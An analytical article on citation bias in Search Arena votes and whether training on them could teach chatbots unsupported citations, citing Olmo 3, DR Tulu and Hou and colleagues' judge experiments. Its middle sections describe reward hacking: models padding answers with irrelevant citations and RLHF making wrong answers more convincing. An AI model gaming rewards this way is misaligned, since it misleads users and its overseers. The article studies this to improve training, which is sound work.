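Arena can already adjust scores for citations by adding citation count to its scoring formula as a style control. In April 2025, it published an adjusted version of its search leaderboard. Adjusting for citation count alone left several models sharing the same rank, and adjusting for the kinds of source cited made little difference. When Arena adjusted for length, citation count and sources together, the top six models lost points and the others' scores barely changed. On the full dataset, Miroyan and colleagues also found that scores converged, especially among models from the same company.

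An adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and the same number of citations. This makes it harder to climb the leaderboard by padding answers with links, but it can also remove credit for useful work. If a model wins because it covers more options and cites a source for each one, the adjustment may lower its score by counting part of that advantage as an effect of citations.

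The adjustment also doesn't account for what the cited pages contain. To adjust for irrelevant citations only, Arena would have to check the cited pages in every battle. Even then, the adjustment would only cancel the advantage associated with irrelevant citations. Deducting points for them would be a judgment about what the leaderboard should value, which Arena can't derive from the votes.

Another option is to hide the citations, as Miroyan and colleagues did in the general chat arena "to avoid vote bias". On a search leaderboard, this would also remove the links voters need to check an answer.

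On Arena's search leaderboard of 29 January 2026, which used 183,043 votes, the top four models were within 17 points of each other. In the 2025 data, a one-unit lead in citations corresponded to about 36 points. If the relationship is similar for newer models, adjusting for citations could reorder the top of the list. It isn't clear whether Arena now makes this adjustment. Arena was still adding models in October 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

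### How developers have used the data

Miroyan and colleagues give Olmo 3 as an example of a model trained with Search Arena, but its developers apparently used only the prompts, not the votes. According to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), GPT-5 picked out prompts that required a search and had long, checkable answers. An agent running on GPT-5 then searched the web and answered them. This produced about 6,600 examples, which the developers trained Olmo 3 to imitate. The prompts came from Search Arena and several other collections. A later stage of training used pairs of better and worse answers, but the report lists no tool-use prompts for that stage.

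Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, developed this procedure for an open model that researches a question and writes a long answer with citations. GPT-5 rated how much searching and planning each Search Arena prompt needed, and the team then kept about 10% of the prompts. They also used Search Arena prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. An LLM judge scored the answers.

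Neither project, as described, could have passed on the voters' preference for citations. Other developers may have trained on the votes without publishing the details.

### Could training on the votes produce unsupported citations?

The argument that it could has four premises:

1. Voters tend to choose answers with more unsupported citations.
2. A reward model trained on the votes learns to give such answers higher scores.
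3. A chatbot trained to raise those scores produces more unsupported citations.
4. No other part of training corrects this.

The evidence for the first premise is the coefficient of 0.273 for irrelevant citations. That estimate is imprecise and doesn't account for length. By contrast, researchers on SciArena tended to vote against bad citations. The other premises matter only if the pattern among ordinary voters is real.

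#### What a reward model learns

An LLM judge can rely on a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences, as Hou and colleagues point out. A standard reward model doesn't take the cited pages as input. Even if voters favour supporting citations over irrelevant ones, the model may give both the same credit because they look alike in the text.

Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs of SciArena answers that the researchers had judged. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was a reward model. None could open the sources. The table shows how a lead of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, with length and content held constant.

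| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models favoured diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did. The reward model, Skywork-Critic, disfavoured extra citations more than any other judge, so reward models don't necessarily favour them. But it dates from 2024, before Search Arena existed, and a reward model trained on Search Arena's votes could behave differently.

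Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers without changing the text. Future publication dates, wrong past dates and scrambled titles each made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping the web addresses between references had a smaller effect of 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was significant for only two of the four judges. Yet of these changes, a swapped address is the closest to an irrelevant citation, because it sends the reader to the wrong page.

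Instructions may do little to change how a judge chooses. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias, the judges made the same choice as without it at least 97% of the time.

The main reason to doubt the second premise is that a reward model takes the whole answer as input. If well-cited answers win because they cover more of the question, the model could learn to score coverage and give little weight to the citations. It is unknown whether 12,652 votes are enough for it to separate coverage from citations.

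#### What the chatbot learns

A reward model's score depends only on its input text. If the model has learned to score answers higher for having citations, adding one raises the score, regardless of why voters preferred answers with citations.

No published study appears to have trained a chatbot on Search Arena's votes and then measured whether its citations supported its claims. The closest evidence concerns features of answers other than citations. *Olmo 3* reports that the preferred answers in training data are often much longer than the rejected ones, and that models trained on such data often learn to write longer answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2024), found that in reading comprehension and programming tasks, training with human feedback could make wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

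Olmo 3's developers reduced the length bias in the chat portion of their data by keeping only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. A developer could balance citation counts in the same way, but this, like style control, would treat supporting and irrelevant citations alike.

Training on the votes might mostly produce better citations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, so a reward model that matched the voters' preferences would reward them as well as irrelevant ones. If relevant pages are easy to find, the chatbot could raise its score by citing them. The incentive to add irrelevant pages would be strongest when relevant ones are scarce or the chatbot has already cited them all.

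#### What other rewards can correct

Developers can combine a reward model with a penalty for bad citations. Suppose the reward model reproduces Search Arena's coefficient exactly, adding 0.273 to an answer's score for each unit of irrelevant citations. The penalty would then have to exceed 0.273 per unit for irrelevant citations to lower the combined score. A penalty of 0.2 would still leave a net gain of 0.073 per unit.

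If a checker misses some irrelevant citations, the penalty on those it catches must be larger. If it catches 60%, the penalty must exceed 0.273/0.6, or about 0.46. A developer couldn't use these figures directly, because they are not per citation.

DR Tulu shows that a reward based on checking citations is practical. Shao and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
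2. An LLM judge reads each claim with the text cited for it. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0.
3. The judge also scores the cited text 1 if it is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.
4. The two scores, r for support and p for relevance, combine into 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
5. The average over all claims makes up 60% of the reward. The other 40% is the share of citations that point to text the model actually retrieved.

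Suppose an answer makes four claims: one has full support, one has partial support, one has an irrelevant citation, and one needs no citation. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If every citation points to retrieved text, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.80. Replacing the irrelevant citation with one that fully supports the claim raises the reward to 0.95.

However, deleting the irrelevant citation leaves the reward at 0.80, because a claim that needs a citation and has none also scores 0. Adding an irrelevant citation next to a supporting one would probably not lower the score, because the judge reads all the text cited for a claim together. If a developer combined this reward with a reward model that favoured citations in general, such additions could still raise the combined reward.

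DR Tulu's main reward may reduce the score for some of this. It comes from a list of criteria that another language model updates during training, partly to penalise tricks it finds in the answers. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying source text word for word to score well on citations.

DR Tulu's citations improved during reinforcement learning. On 100 questions about scientific literature, its score for citation precision (roughly, how many citations support their claims) rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and its score for citation recall (how many claims have adequate support) rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The citation reward was one of several, so it may not account for all of the gain.

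Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 training steps because it had stopped improving and was slowing the training down. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. This suggests that the model needed the reward to keep citing well, although the drop could have had other causes. They also compared two shorter runs from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. Average benchmark scores were similar, at 60.6 and 61.2. But both runs followed 650 steps of training with the citation reward, and the published comparison doesn't give separate citation scores.

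The fourth premise is therefore false for at least one model but could still be true of others. On the same literature questions, citation precision was 77.4 for OpenAI Deep Research, 68.5 for Gemini 3 Pro with search and 47.3 for Perplexity Deep Research, all systems from 2025. The comparison with DR Tulu is uneven because DR Tulu supplied the exact passages it relied on, while the evaluators had to download whole pages for systems that gave only links. It is also unclear from the scores whether training on human preferences contributed to the errors.

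Improving the votes would address the problem before a reward model learns from them. Hou and colleagues suggest giving human judges clear criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passage of a source, and giving LLM judges access to the cited documents. On a public site like Search Arena, showing the relevant passage next to each citation would let voters check a claim without leaving the page, though they would still have to choose to read it.
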